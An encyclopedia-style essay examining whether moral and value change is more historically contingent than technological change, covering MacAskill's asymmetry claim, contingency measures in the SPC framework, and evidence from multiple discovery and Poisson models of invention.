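# Whether moral and value change is more historically contingent than technological change

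## The claim that values could have gone otherwise and technologies could not

Historical contingency is the degree to which an outcome depends on a particular event or choice, without which it would have come later or never. Historians debate the contingency of single events, such as wars and revolutions, while some philosophers ask whether chance and choice affect a civilisation's moral outlook more than its technology. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill asks whether the abolition of slavery is more like the use of electricity, which would have spread sooner or later once people had the idea, or the wearing of neckties, which became the custom in most of the business world but could easily have been some other custom.

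MacAskill sees merit in both answers on slavery. He was more definite about the general pattern in *Will MacAskill*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortly before the book came out. He said that economic and technological progress is "very non-contingent" in the long run, and that moral progress is much more contingent. The general form of this view is the asymmetry claim, which holds that values and institutions are more contingent than technologies.

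The claim matters most to longtermists. As MacAskill told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they believe that improving the very long-run future is one of the main moral tasks of the present. They reason that future people matter, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that people alive now can make those future lives better.

The last of those premises depends on contingency, because an action has little long-run effect if its result would have come anyway. Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder behind the Green Revolution in farming, sometimes gets credit for saving a billion lives. MacAskill told Patel that other people would have made similar advances soon afterwards, so Borlaug's own contribution was perhaps tens of millions of lives, saved because the advances came sooner. He sees economic growth similarly over the long run, because faster growth helps a civilisation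 reach its technological ceiling sooner but does not raise the ceiling. For this reason, *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) includes contingency among the three factors that determine how much value an event adds. If the asymmetry claim is true, people who want to alter the distant future have a reason to prioritise work on values over speeding up inventions.

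### What counts as a technology and what counts as a value

A technology is a device or method, together with the knowledge behind it, that people use to get a practical result. A value is a view about what is good or worth protecting, for instance that the suffering of animals matters. A moral norm is a shared rule of conduct that people back with praise and blame, such as the rule against eating pork. An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles, such as marriage, a parliament or slavery.

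"Technology" covers at least four things that can differ in contingency: the underlying capability, the particular design, the date it appears, and the use people make of it. Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, bases much of his case for inevitability on the difference between capability and design. In *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), he holds that electric incandescent light was bound to come, but that Edison's coil of carbonised bamboo glowing in a vacuum bulb was not. He explains this with a funnel borrowed from the inventor Danny Hillis. Tens of thousands of people may conceive of the same invention at once, but fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to do it. Of those, one in ten work through the practical details, and one in ten of that group get a design to run for long. Usually only one person gets the invention established. The numbers are illustrative, not measured,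 but they show how a bulb of some kind could be close to certain even though Edison's design was unlikely.

Kelly's claims about dates go further than his evidence. He says even Einstein was only "maybe 10 years" ahead of his rivals, but his source, the biographer Walter Isaacson, wrote "at least ten years or more". Kelly treats Isaacson's minimum as a maximum. MacAskill told Patel he thought someone else would soon have found special relativity, but that general relativity plausibly came decades early.

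Use is the least predictable of the four, as Kelly's own best example shows. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, separated by enmity or secrecy, each worked out the four-factor formula, an equation engineers need to calculate the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction. Their notation and assumptions differed. Four teams treated the result as mere theory, two built it into their experiments, and one of those two made a bomb. Even if physicists of the 1940s were bound to find the formula, a great deal may still have depended on who did what with it.

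"Value" also needs dividing into what people say they believe, what they commonly do, and what the law requires, since these often differ. According to Wyman-McCarthy in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, the historian Christopher Brown stresses that most eighteenth-century Britons sensed that slavery and the slave trade were wrong, but that this feeling alone moved few of them to act. Law can also change before practice does. Mauritania abolished slavery in 1980 but made owning a person a crime only in 2007. Whether antislavery was contingent is therefore several questions, which may have different answers. For example, disapproval of slavery could have been likely in many possible histories even if the British statute of 1833 was likely in very few.

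These divisions expose a weakness in the comparison between electricity and neckties, which sets a broad capability against a single design. Some mark of rank in men's dress might well appear in almost any history, and MacAskill himself remarks that other indicators of status could have served the same purpose as the necktie. Edison's bamboo filament, also a specific design, was about as hard to foresee as the necktie. Describing technology broadly and custom narrowly can make technology look inevitable and custom look arbitrary. A fair test has to describe both at the same level of generality, comparing electric light with disapproval of slavery, for example, or a particular patent with a particular act of parliament.

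### Later, or never

MacAskill calls something contingent if it could plausibly have gone a different way, as he explained in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours. It need not have happened by accident, so a campaign that its leaders planned for decades can be highly contingent if it might have failed or never begun.

Thomas Moynihan, who studies the history of ideas about the future, illustrates contingency with a man who stops to buy a coffee and so misses his bus. If another bus comes ten minutes later and takes him to the same office, his arrival shows timing contingency, because only the time he arrived depended on the coffee. But if he was on his way to a job interview, the firm hired someone else while he waited, and he spent his life in another trade, his career shows outcome contingency, because whether he got the job at all depended on the coffee.

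Much of the dispute over abolition is about whether abolitionists changed the outcome or only its timing. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of the book, the philosopher Michael Plant (2023) finds it hard to believe that slavery would never have ended without the early abolitionists. Other rights movements suggest to him that many people come to the same moral ideas at around the same time, and he puts the contingency of such changes at decades. He adds that bringing the end of slavery forward by even 300 years would be a magnificent achievement, but a disappointing one for somebody who wants to influence the next million years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the reviewer grants that abolitionists clearly made slavery end sooner, but asks whether it would have lasted until 1950, or until today, without them. Neither reviewer offers much historical evidence, but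 they do show that a longtermist needs to establish outcome contingency, or at least a very long delay.

Nobody can observe how history would have gone otherwise, so writers on both sides imagine restarting it from an earlier date with small changes and ask what would recur. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould popularized this thought experiment as "replaying life's tape", and he expected any replay of evolution to turn out radically different. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy applies it to technology. He asks whether, if human history had taken another path shortly after our species evolved, people would still have invented wheels, steam engines and computers, or instead devices that work on principles alien to us.

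Convergence means that separate societies, or separate reruns of history, reach the same result from different starting points. If walkers from different villages all end up at the same bridge, the river probably has only one crossing. Convergence happened with the blowgun. Hunters in the Amazon and in the islands of Southeast Asia both came up with a long tube, a poisoned dart padded with fibre, and an odd stance with both hands close to the mouth. Kelly considers the two traditions independent, and it is hard to see how one could have copied the other.

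Worldwide agreement on its own is much weaker evidence, because it can result from one culture's practice spreading to the others. People sing "Happy Birthday" to the same tune in almost all major languages, and MacAskill, who thinks the tune is dreadful, points out that it merely became the standard first. He explains the spread of monogamy similarly. Most societies in history have not been monogamous, but European powers spread the practice through colonial rule, and other countries imitated them because they looked rich and strong.

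### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the asymmetry claim is that if history were rerun many times, values would on average vary more from run to run than technologies described at a comparable level. This allows exceptions on both sides. MacAskill himself gives the example of valuing the care of children, which should appear nearly everywhere because a society without that value would fare badly against its neighbours.

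The strong form of the claim is that technologies arrive regardless of who lives, who dies and what anyone decides, while values could have turned out differently. A single important technology that humanity could easily have missed for good would refute it, whereas the weak form could still be true if there were dozens. The strong form also applies only where technological improvement is already the rule, a condition its defenders tend to leave out. Clancy limits his question to such societies and calls the condition "hardly a given". MacAskill concedes something close to this. He told Patel that before the Industrial Revolution the arrival of a technology could be contingent by centuries or even thousands of years, and that only since then has the figure fallen to decades. He therefore holds that technologies show timing contingency, sometimes a great deal of it, and that moral changes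 can show outcome contingency.

His main argument for the difference is competition. If only one of thousands of societies is growing, it eventually becomes the whole economy. This can happen quickly by historical standards. If 999 equal economies stand still and one more of the same size grows at 2 per cent a year, it is as large as all the rest together after about 350 years and accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total after 600. A technology that drives such growth, such as steam power, therefore spreads through the world economy even if the other societies reject it.

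The argument from competition is good as far as it goes, but it covers only technologies that bring wealth or power, and it also covers values that do. The asymmetry claim needs a further premise, that many important values have little effect on how fast a society grows or how well it fights, so competition does not select for or against them. Most of the world's vegetarians live in India because of religious teachings thousands of years old, and MacAskill wonders whether factory farming would exist on its present scale if India had industrialised first. He guesses that China and other countries would have reached today's technology without Western liberal culture, perhaps a little later. He also suggests that one could reasonably give even odds to a world with current technology and widespread slavery. He admits that these are guesses about a history that happened only once.

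MacAskill's main supporter among historians is Brown, who calls the origins of British abolitionism "deeply contingent", though Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown emphasises the unusual moment after Britain lost its American colonies, while MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists. Modernisation theorists, social scientists who expect industry, schooling and rising incomes to shift a society's values in a broadly predictable direction, disagree with both. If they are right, values are less contingent than the asymmetry claim requires.

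Other critics dispute the claim about technology. Kelly defends it, siding with the sociologist William Ogburn, who compiled a long list with Dorothy Thomas in the 1920s of inventions that several people had made independently. MacAskill holds a similar view. He looked for inferior technical standards that had become permanent, of which the QWERTY keyboard is the stock example, and reported finding "approximately zero" plausible cases. He reasons that a person who was going to type for a million years would bother to switch to a better layout. Historians of technology generally distrust this view, which they call technological determinism, and point to inventions that money, politics or taste pushed in one direction when another was possible.

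Clancy takes a position between the two camps. He thinks early accidents strongly influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major paradigms eventually appear one way or another. A defender of the weak form of the claim can accept both views, provided that values are even more contingent.

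## How contingency can be measured

To claim that moral change is more contingent than invention, we need a way to measure the contingency of both. The SPC framework, which MacAskill and colleagues devised to estimate how much value an event adds, includes such a measure. It applies to any feature of the world that adds or removes value, such as a single headache or the future existence of human civilisation.

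Let T be the time the feature lasts if the event happens, and V the total value it contributes in that time. ΔT and ΔV are the differences the event makes to T and V, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Significance, persistence and contingency are then:

Sig = ΔV/ΔT

Per = T

Con = ΔT/T

Multiplying the three cancels the durations and leaves ΔV, the value the event added. In the simplest case, the event only adds to the time the feature exists, and Con is the share of the feature's lifetime that is due to the event. Con is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event made no difference to how long the feature lasted.

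MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a feature that could contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, the feature is present only in periods 2 and 3. With the event, it is present in all four, so its persistence is 4. Its contingency is 1/2 because two of the four periods depend on the event. Those two periods contribute 1 and 8 units, so ΔV is 9. Significance is the average over the added periods, or 9/2. Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency (9/2 × 4 × 1/2) gives 9, which equals ΔV.

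Significance in this sense depends on the counterfactual, just as contingency does, and it differs from the feature's ordinary average, which is 15/4 per period with the event and 6/2 without it. The paper therefore offers an alternative in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. With the same numbers, contingency rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the event accounts for half of the feature's time but nine of its fifteen units of value. The two versions agree when a feature contributes the same value every year, as in all the invented cases below.

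Since nobody knows how long slavery would have lasted without the abolitionists, any real estimate has to use expected values, averages over the possibilities weighted by their probabilities. Con is then the change in expected duration divided by expected duration. MacAskill and colleagues warn that this ratio is not the average of the contingencies in each possibility, and that multiplying average significance, average persistence and average contingency does not generally give the expected gain.

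Suppose a reform is worth one unit a year and has two equally likely futures. In one it lasts 1,000 years, all of them due to the campaign for it. In the other it lasts 100 years, 20 of them due to the campaign. The expected gain is 510 units. Average persistence is 550 years and average contingency is 0.6, but their product is only 330. Multiplying the averages understates the gain because contingency is higher in the future where the reform lasts longer. The correct value of Con is 510/550, or about 0.93.

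Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, dismisses the framework as a simplified felicific calculus, the old utilitarian scheme for adding up pleasures by their intensity, duration, certainty and other properties. Hyde matches contingency with certainty, but an outcome can be certain without being contingent. Tomorrow's sunrise, for example, is certain but doesn't depend on any campaign.

### Combining delay with the chance of never

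The same definitions give a formula that covers both timing contingency and outcome contingency. Suppose an event brings about an outcome now, and the outcome lasts to the end of a horizon of T years. Without the event, there is a probability p that the outcome would never have come. Otherwise it would have come d years late and lasted T − d years. The expected duration without the event is therefore (1 − p)(T − d). Subtracting this from T and dividing by T gives:

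Con = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d/T)

This equals p + (1 − p)d/T. The first term is the contribution of outcome contingency, and the second is the contribution of timing contingency.

Take an invention that someone makes 20 years before anyone else would have, and that was bound to come. Here p is 0 and d is 20, so over 1,000 years Con is 0.02. Now take a moral change that had an even chance of never happening and would otherwise have come a century late. With p at 0.5 and d at 100, Con is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55. The chance of never contributes 0.5 of that and the delay only 0.05. Longer horizons widen the gap:

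| Horizon in years | Con of the invention | Expected years added | Con of the moral change | Expected years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.55 | 550 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.505 | 5,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 20 | 0.50005 | 500,050 |

The early invention adds 20 years however long the future is, so its contingency approaches zero as the future gets longer, while the contingency of the moral change approaches p. Over a million years, even the 300-year head start that Plant imagined for abolition gives a Con of 0.0003.

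In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gets a similar result for progress as a whole. He imagines bringing humanity's future forward by a short time δt. If something external, such as the death of the sun, fixes the date when humanity ends, the gain is roughly (v_τ − v_0)δt, where v_0 is the value humanity produces per year now and v_τ is the value per year at the end. This formula does not include the length of the future. If the end also comes δt sooner, perhaps because a dangerous technology arrives sooner, the gain becomes a loss of about v_0δt, provided v_0 is positive. The formula for Con assumes a fixed horizon, so it leaves out this possibility.

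The size of the asymmetry also depends on how certain it is that someone else would eventually have made the invention. If there were a 1 per cent chance that no one else ever would, its maker would add about 10,000 expected years over a million-year horizon, rather than 20. That is still far less than the moral change adds, but nearly all of it comes from a probability too small to estimate well from history. Over long horizons, the dispute is mostly about p, but evidence that two inventors were only a few years apart mainly bears on d.

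A highly contingent outcome can still add little value. A norm that would never have existed without one campaigner has a Con of 1, the maximum, even if it fades after 30 years. If this norm and the invention and moral change discussed earlier are each worth one unit a year, then over the 1,000-year horizon the norm adds 30 units, the invention 20 and the moral change 550. The norm would have to be worth more than 18 units a year to match the moral change.

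### How broadly to name the outcome

To estimate p, one must first say what counts as the outcome. The philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015) make this point about animals in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*. Blubber is one kind of insulation, so any rerun of evolution that produces blubber also produces insulation, but a rerun can produce insulation without blubber. In human history too, broadening the description of an outcome can lower p or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it.

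Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, review experiments that rerun evolution on a small scale, often by starting identical populations of microbes in identical conditions. The populations tend to reach similar overall fitness, but they differ more in particular traits and still more in their genes. In one experiment, adaptation to the laboratory was highly repeatable across twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, but only one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 65,000 generations.

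The problem is serious for the asymmetry claim because inventions and values can each be named at many levels:

| Level of description | Technology | Value or institution |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | A way of recording language | Some limit on who may own whom |
| Middle | An alphabet | A ban on owning anyone |
| Narrow | The Latin alphabet | The British act of 1833 |

As with electricity and neckties, only entries in the same row can be compared fairly. Comparing entries from different rows can make either technology or morality look more contingent than it is. For example, comparing the Latin alphabet with the existence of some limit on who may own whom would make technology look more contingent than morality.

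Even when comparing technologies with one another, it is easy to compare a broad outcome with a narrow one by mistake. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution was overdetermined, meaning that other causes would have brought it about anyway, because farming began independently in at least five parts of the world. He contrasts it with the phonetic alphabet, which arose only once. But farming is a much broader outcome than an alphabet, and writing, which is closer to farming in breadth, also began independently more than once.

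No unit of breadth works for both inventions and values, so putting two outcomes in the same row is partly a matter of judgement. Stephen Jay Gould's case for contingency in evolution had a similar weakness. He accepted that physical laws make the general forms of organisms predictable, but held that almost everything interesting lies in the details. As Powell and Mariscal object, he gave no argument for this. With values, there is at least a practical reason to care about some details. A limit on slavery and a complete ban leave very different numbers of people enslaved, whereas all alphabets do much the same job. Someone choosing what to work on should therefore use the level of description at which outcomes differ in value, even if that level is broader for technologies than for morals. But testing whether moral change is more contingent than technological change still requires describing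 both at equal breadth.

The answer also depends on where the rerun starts. Electric light is much more likely to appear in a rerun from 1870 than in one from 10,000 BC, so inventions and moral changes need to be compared from similar starting dates. It also matters whether the rerun removes a single event or varies many conditions at once. Suppose three people were each ready and able to lead a successful campaign. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so the Con of each is zero, yet the campaign would fail if all three were removed. *Historical contingency* (1997) avoids this problem by defining an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. That definition suits the asymmetry claim, which is about how outcomes vary across many possible histories, while Con suits decisions about whether a particular action is worth taking.

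### Where estimates come from

Values have changed a great deal, but that does not show they could have changed differently. Hyde raises this objection to MacAskill, arguing that without a theory of why moral progress happens, MacAskill cannot rule out that it follows a fixed course. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to technology, where rapid change could also be either contingent or fixed. Evidence about contingency must therefore come from something other than the record of change itself.

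The best evidence would be many independent cases, but repeated outcomes are often less independent than they look. Anole lizards on separate Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same set of body types, and some biologists have taken this as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reply that the lizards began with very similar bodies and ways of developing, so the islands were not independent tests. A few similarities between distant lineages can therefore be stronger evidence against contingency than dozens between close relatives. Powell and Mariscal also point out that insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but that this does little to help predict what would evolve in a history without ants.

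Societies are harder to treat as independent cases than lizards because they copy one another, as they did with monogamy. Inventors who build on the same earlier discovery aren't fully independent either. If they arrive at the same invention, that suggests the last step was likely, but it doesn't show whether the earlier discovery was likely too.

The Americas and Afro-Eurasia come closest to two long, separate histories, but two is a small sample. An outcome with a 50% chance of appearing in each would appear in both a quarter of the time. A single origin doesn't establish contingency either, because the first version of something useful can spread so quickly that nobody has a reason to invent it again.

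Missing records add a further bias. Inventions that nobody thought of left no record, so a list of inventions made several times is little help in estimating how many useful technologies humanity has missed. Moral movements that failed early often left few documents, which makes the successful ones look more inevitable than they were, though historians can recover some of the failed ones.

Near misses are another source of evidence. In June 1914 several armed conspirators waited for Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. One threw a bomb that failed to kill him, and another shot him later that day after his driver took a wrong turn. The assassination could easily have failed, but that doesn't show whether a great European war would then have come a few years later or not at all.

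Experts also judge near misses partly by what they already believe. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) found that professional observers of world politics tended to reject claims that history had almost gone another way when those claims threatened their preferred explanation of the past. They tended to welcome such claims when the claims rescued their own failed forecasts. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found more resistance to such claims among experts who were committed to a general law of history and liked settled explanations. A survey asking experts whether abolition nearly failed would therefore reflect their theories as well as the evidence.

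Counterfactual arguments are attempts to work out what would have happened if some event had gone differently. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, values them as a way to recognise contingency and investigate causes. They are also unavoidable, since any claim that the abolitionists ended slavery sooner includes a claim about what would have happened without them. But the uncertainty grows with every step. If an argument has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is only about one in three.

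Statistical regularities can be used to assess contingency without relying on a single imagined history. If countries with very different traditions adopt similar values as they grow richer, that is evidence against the view that values are mostly accidental. But these countries have traded with, conquered and imitated one another, so they are not independent cases, and all of them belong to the one history that happened. A pattern may also predict how later countries follow the first without explaining why the first changed as it did. It may hold for a broad tendency, such as greater tolerance, even if the success of a particular moral cause depends on chance.

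Academic training affects which of these kinds of evidence people trust. Historians who study one case closely see how many details the outcome depended on, so they tend to see it as contingent, while social scientists who compare many countries look for regularities and tend to see less contingency. MacAskill's reliance on historians for the case of abolition may therefore raise his estimate of p, and relying on cross-country surveys could lower it.

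Some historians, however, may be as inclined towards inevitability as any social scientist. In a class on forecasting published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that many historians still agree in some form with E. H. Carr, who thought counterfactuals a frivolous parlour game and wanted to explain why events had to unfold as they did. Tetlock contrasted Carr with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who held that causal claims about the past depend on counterfactuals.

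## Why the same inventions are made more than once

The best-known evidence that technologies would have arrived without their inventors is multiple discovery, in which different people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876. According to Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, at least three other people had built working telephones years earlier. If Bell had died as a child, people would very probably still have had telephones by 1900.

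Ogburn explained such coincidences by what inventors already had to work with. Most of any invention comes from earlier ones. The inventors of the telegraph had batteries, coils and circuits, and its code and sounder built on the alphabet and the electric bell. Needing an invention is not enough if an essential part is missing. People wanted to save dying infants long before they knew how, and a practical aeroplane needed an engine that was both light and powerful, which ruled out steam.

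Once the parts of an invention exist, many people can look for the next step at the same time. They have learned from the same books, can buy the same materials and often compete for the same market. Physical laws also limit what they can find. In the 1840s the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each worked out the position of the same unseen planet, Neptune. They calculated different orbits, but these happened to put the planet in about the same place in 1846.

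Finally, users keep what works and is worth paying for. Two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did. Kelly writes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that Westinghouse saw no French market for it and closed the laboratory, while the United States invested heavily in semiconductors. If nobody takes up a discovery, someone may have to make it again. Gregor Mendel presented his work on heredity in 1865, but it had little influence until three botanists reached similar results in 1900.

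### From a list of cases to a claim of inevitability

Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list contains 148 cases of multiple discovery. By their own account, they worked from published histories, mostly of the last few centuries, though Kelly describes them combing through scientists' letters and notebooks. Where the histories disagreed, they followed the general practice, and they put question marks beside doubtful names and dates. They left out the circulation of the blood because the contributions of Andrea Cesalpino (1571) and William Harvey (1616) differed too much. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know them in advance and they do not depend on any single inventor.

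Most entries on the list are scientific. Its final group, practical machines such as the sewing machine and the balloon, has only 13 entries, although the telegraph, the telephone and photography appear earlier. This matters for the asymmetry claim because a discovery about nature can vary less than the design of a device. Everyone who correctly works out how gases expand will arrive at the same law, but engineers can build a reaping machine in many ways.

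The American sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in 1961. He called a discovery made by only one person a singleton and a discovery made by more than one a multiple. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so only singletons need a special explanation. He thought many singletons would have become multiples if news of the first discovery had not stopped everyone else. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for example, wrote that he had begun work on some questions, saw that several authors were following the same line, and turned to something else.

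Merton thought that whether a discovery was inevitable depended partly on what people did. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem to avoid duplication, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. To those who point to geniuses, he replied that other scientists would eventually have made the same discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to do what one genius did.

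Kelly argues from such cases that inventions are inevitable. If they are, he reasons, inventors should be interchangeable and the same inventions should recur, and he thinks both are true. He cites historians who list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. He also relies on technical trends that hold steady despite attempts to shift them, and on the similar order in which people on separate continents invented their tools. But repeated invention doesn't prove inevitability, because inventions that were merely likely would also be made more than once.

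### How many multiples chance would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Simonton modelled multiple discovery with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events happen when many people each have a small, independent chance of causing one. Suppose n people could each make a certain discovery during some period, each with a small probability q. The average number of discoverers is μ = nq, and the probability that exactly k people make the discovery is:

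P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). If μ is 1, then out of 1,000 possible discoveries, about 368 will have no discoverer in that period, 368 will have one, 184 two, 61 three and 19 four or more. People therefore make about 26 per cent of the possible discoveries more than once.

Misses become rarer the longer people keep looking. The probability that a discovery is still unmade after t periods is e^(−μt), which for μ = 1 falls to 0.7 per cent after five periods. Losing one discoverer then matters little, because there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody else makes the discovery in the same period, and if nobody does, the further wait averages one period. In the formula for Con, d is short and p is close to zero, so only timing contingency remains, and it fades as the horizon gets longer.

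Kelly reports that Simonton combined several lists into one of 1,546 cases, and that the proportions of discoveries made independently two, three or more times fitted a Poisson distribution. But the lists leave out discoveries made only once and those never made, so the numbers of both have to be estimated from the model. The lists also do not show whether the period being modelled is five years or fifty. The model further assumes that μ, the expected number of times a discovery is made, is the same for every discovery.

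Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, challenge that last assumption with data from more than 40 million journal articles. They use the disruption index, a measure of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and treated papers that shared a most-cited reference as multiples of one another. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, both count as having displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness.

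Large multiples are more common than a Poisson distribution predicts, a pattern called a long tail. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's 264 cases, in 1,434 of Simonton's and in 880 from a database of protein structures. They conclude that the Poisson model is wrong but that Merton was right about inevitability.

The long tail in fact weakens the case for inevitability. It is what one would expect if some discoveries are easier than others or attract more people. Suppose the average μ is still 1, but half of the possible discoveries are easy, with a μ of 1.9, and half are hard, with a μ of 0.1:

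| | All equally easy | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the first period | 37% | 53% |
| Made once in the first period | 37% | 19% |
| Made more than once in the first period | 26% | 29% |
| Still unmade after five periods | 0.7% | 30% |

The share of multiples hardly changes, but the share of discoveries still unmade after five periods rises from under 1 per cent to 30 per cent. Nearly all the multiples are easy discoveries, so a list of multiples is a poor guide to the hard ones. People would eventually make the hard discoveries if they kept looking, but it would take ten times as long as in the first column.

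Li and colleagues also define multiples loosely. Two papers can share a most-cited reference without making the same discovery, and whoever wrote the later one may have read the earlier one. Li and colleagues show that a highly disruptive paper and its most-cited reference share a field 62 per cent of the time, against about 1.5 per cent by chance. But they divide science into only 292 fields, one of which is the whole of molecular biology.

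*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) reports that the index can also hide real multiples. In November 1974 two teams announced that they had discovered the same particle, the J/ψ meson, and cited each other's papers. Later papers that cited both teams therefore counted towards Nⱼ, which lowered one team's D from 0.80 to −0.64. Kim and colleagues instead looked for physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in similar contexts, and found 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked 80 highly cited papers by hand. In 34 of them, the researchers acknowledged that others had made the discovery independently. Another 30 came from researchers who had spread one discovery over several papers. Citation data can therefore make multiples look either rarer or more common than they are.

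### How often researchers duplicate one another

Researchers who want to know how likely an ordinary idea is to be discovered twice have to start from all ideas, not from known multiples. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies that come close to this. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics. About 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through their projects on average, which implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project.

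A scientist who works on enough projects will probably be beaten to a result at least once, even if the risk in each project is small. At a risk of 2.5 per cent per project, someone who has worked on 40 projects has a 64 per cent chance of this happening. The career figures from Hagstrom's survey, which Kelly treats as some of the strongest evidence that duplication is normal, could therefore be high even if duplication is rare in any one project.

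Later studies that Clancy reviews found similar or lower rates. Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists deposit nearly all their models before publication, and found that independent teams had duplicated one another on 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Painter and colleagues found that 5.6 per cent of 3,488 technical terms new to evolutionary medicine were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 or 3 per cent is more realistic, because some of those papers had the same author. The rate is far lower for patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the United States Patent Office issued 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02 per cent of the patents from a comparable period.

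These rates give a rough length for the periods in the Poisson model. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of making a discovery each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years. At 2.5 per cent a year, μ takes about 40 years to reach 1, so five periods last about 200 years, after which under 1 per cent of discoveries remain unmade.

Important discoveries probably come faster because more people look for them. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. If the chance of finding an important idea were 10 per cent a year, as Clancy supposes it might be, there would be a 12 per cent chance of waiting 20 years for it, and five waits in a row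 would take less than 50 years. He did not measure the 10 per cent, and it applies only to ideas that people can see are important. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Kelly's statement that the next step seems to emerge "as if on cue". They are weaker evidence against the longtermist version of the claim, in which a delay of a century hardly matters. Even if the chance of someone making a discovery is only 0.1 per cent a year, it is 63 per cent over 1,000 years. But that assumes that people keep searching for 1,000 years and that the yearly chance does not fall. Clancy points out that the chance could rise if new knowledge makes a missed discovery easier, or could fall if the field moves on.

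### Whether the cases are independent and really the same

A defender of inevitability can reply that the measured rates are too low, because people who hear of a rival's success usually stop. Hadamard did, and nobody would have counted the questions he dropped as multiples. This is a fair point about the rates, but it also makes Merton's hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any singleton as an interrupted multiple. Merton seems to have noticed this himself. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

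The number of multiples also depends on what counts as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas credit the flying machine to the Wright brothers, Samuel Langley and others, although Langley never got a piloted aircraft to fly. They list Archimedes and Simon Stevin as independent discoverers of the principle of hydrostatics, but Stevin worked about 1,800 years later and knew Archimedes' writings. The patent disputes involve a much stricter test of sameness, which is probably one reason they are so rare.

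Strict definitions do not eliminate multiples, though. *Re-inventing Willis* counts a mathematical model as rediscovered only if later researchers used the same approach. The branching process, a model of how a family or a chain reaction grows or dies out, was first discovered in the 1840s, and the paper still lists six rediscoveries over the next century. Defenders can also compare broad capabilities, such as powered flight, if they describe values just as broadly.

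A harder problem is that discoveries counted as separate may not be independent. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Li and colleagues count James Watson and Francis Crick's double helix as a separate discovery from the work of Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results. Such pairs are weak evidence that the same discoveries would have been made without Malthus or X-ray crystallography.

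Kelly believes that someone would have found natural selection even if Darwin and Wallace had died and nobody had read Malthus. In an earlier essay he suggested Jean-Baptiste Lamarck as the substitute, but Lamarck died in 1829, almost 30 years before Darwin and Wallace announced the theory. A better reply is that people were also looking for each of the earlier steps. In the Poisson model with μ = 1, losing the first discoverer of any one step delays that step by one period on average, and the later steps can still follow. This reply fails if very few people were looking for a step or if they stopped looking.

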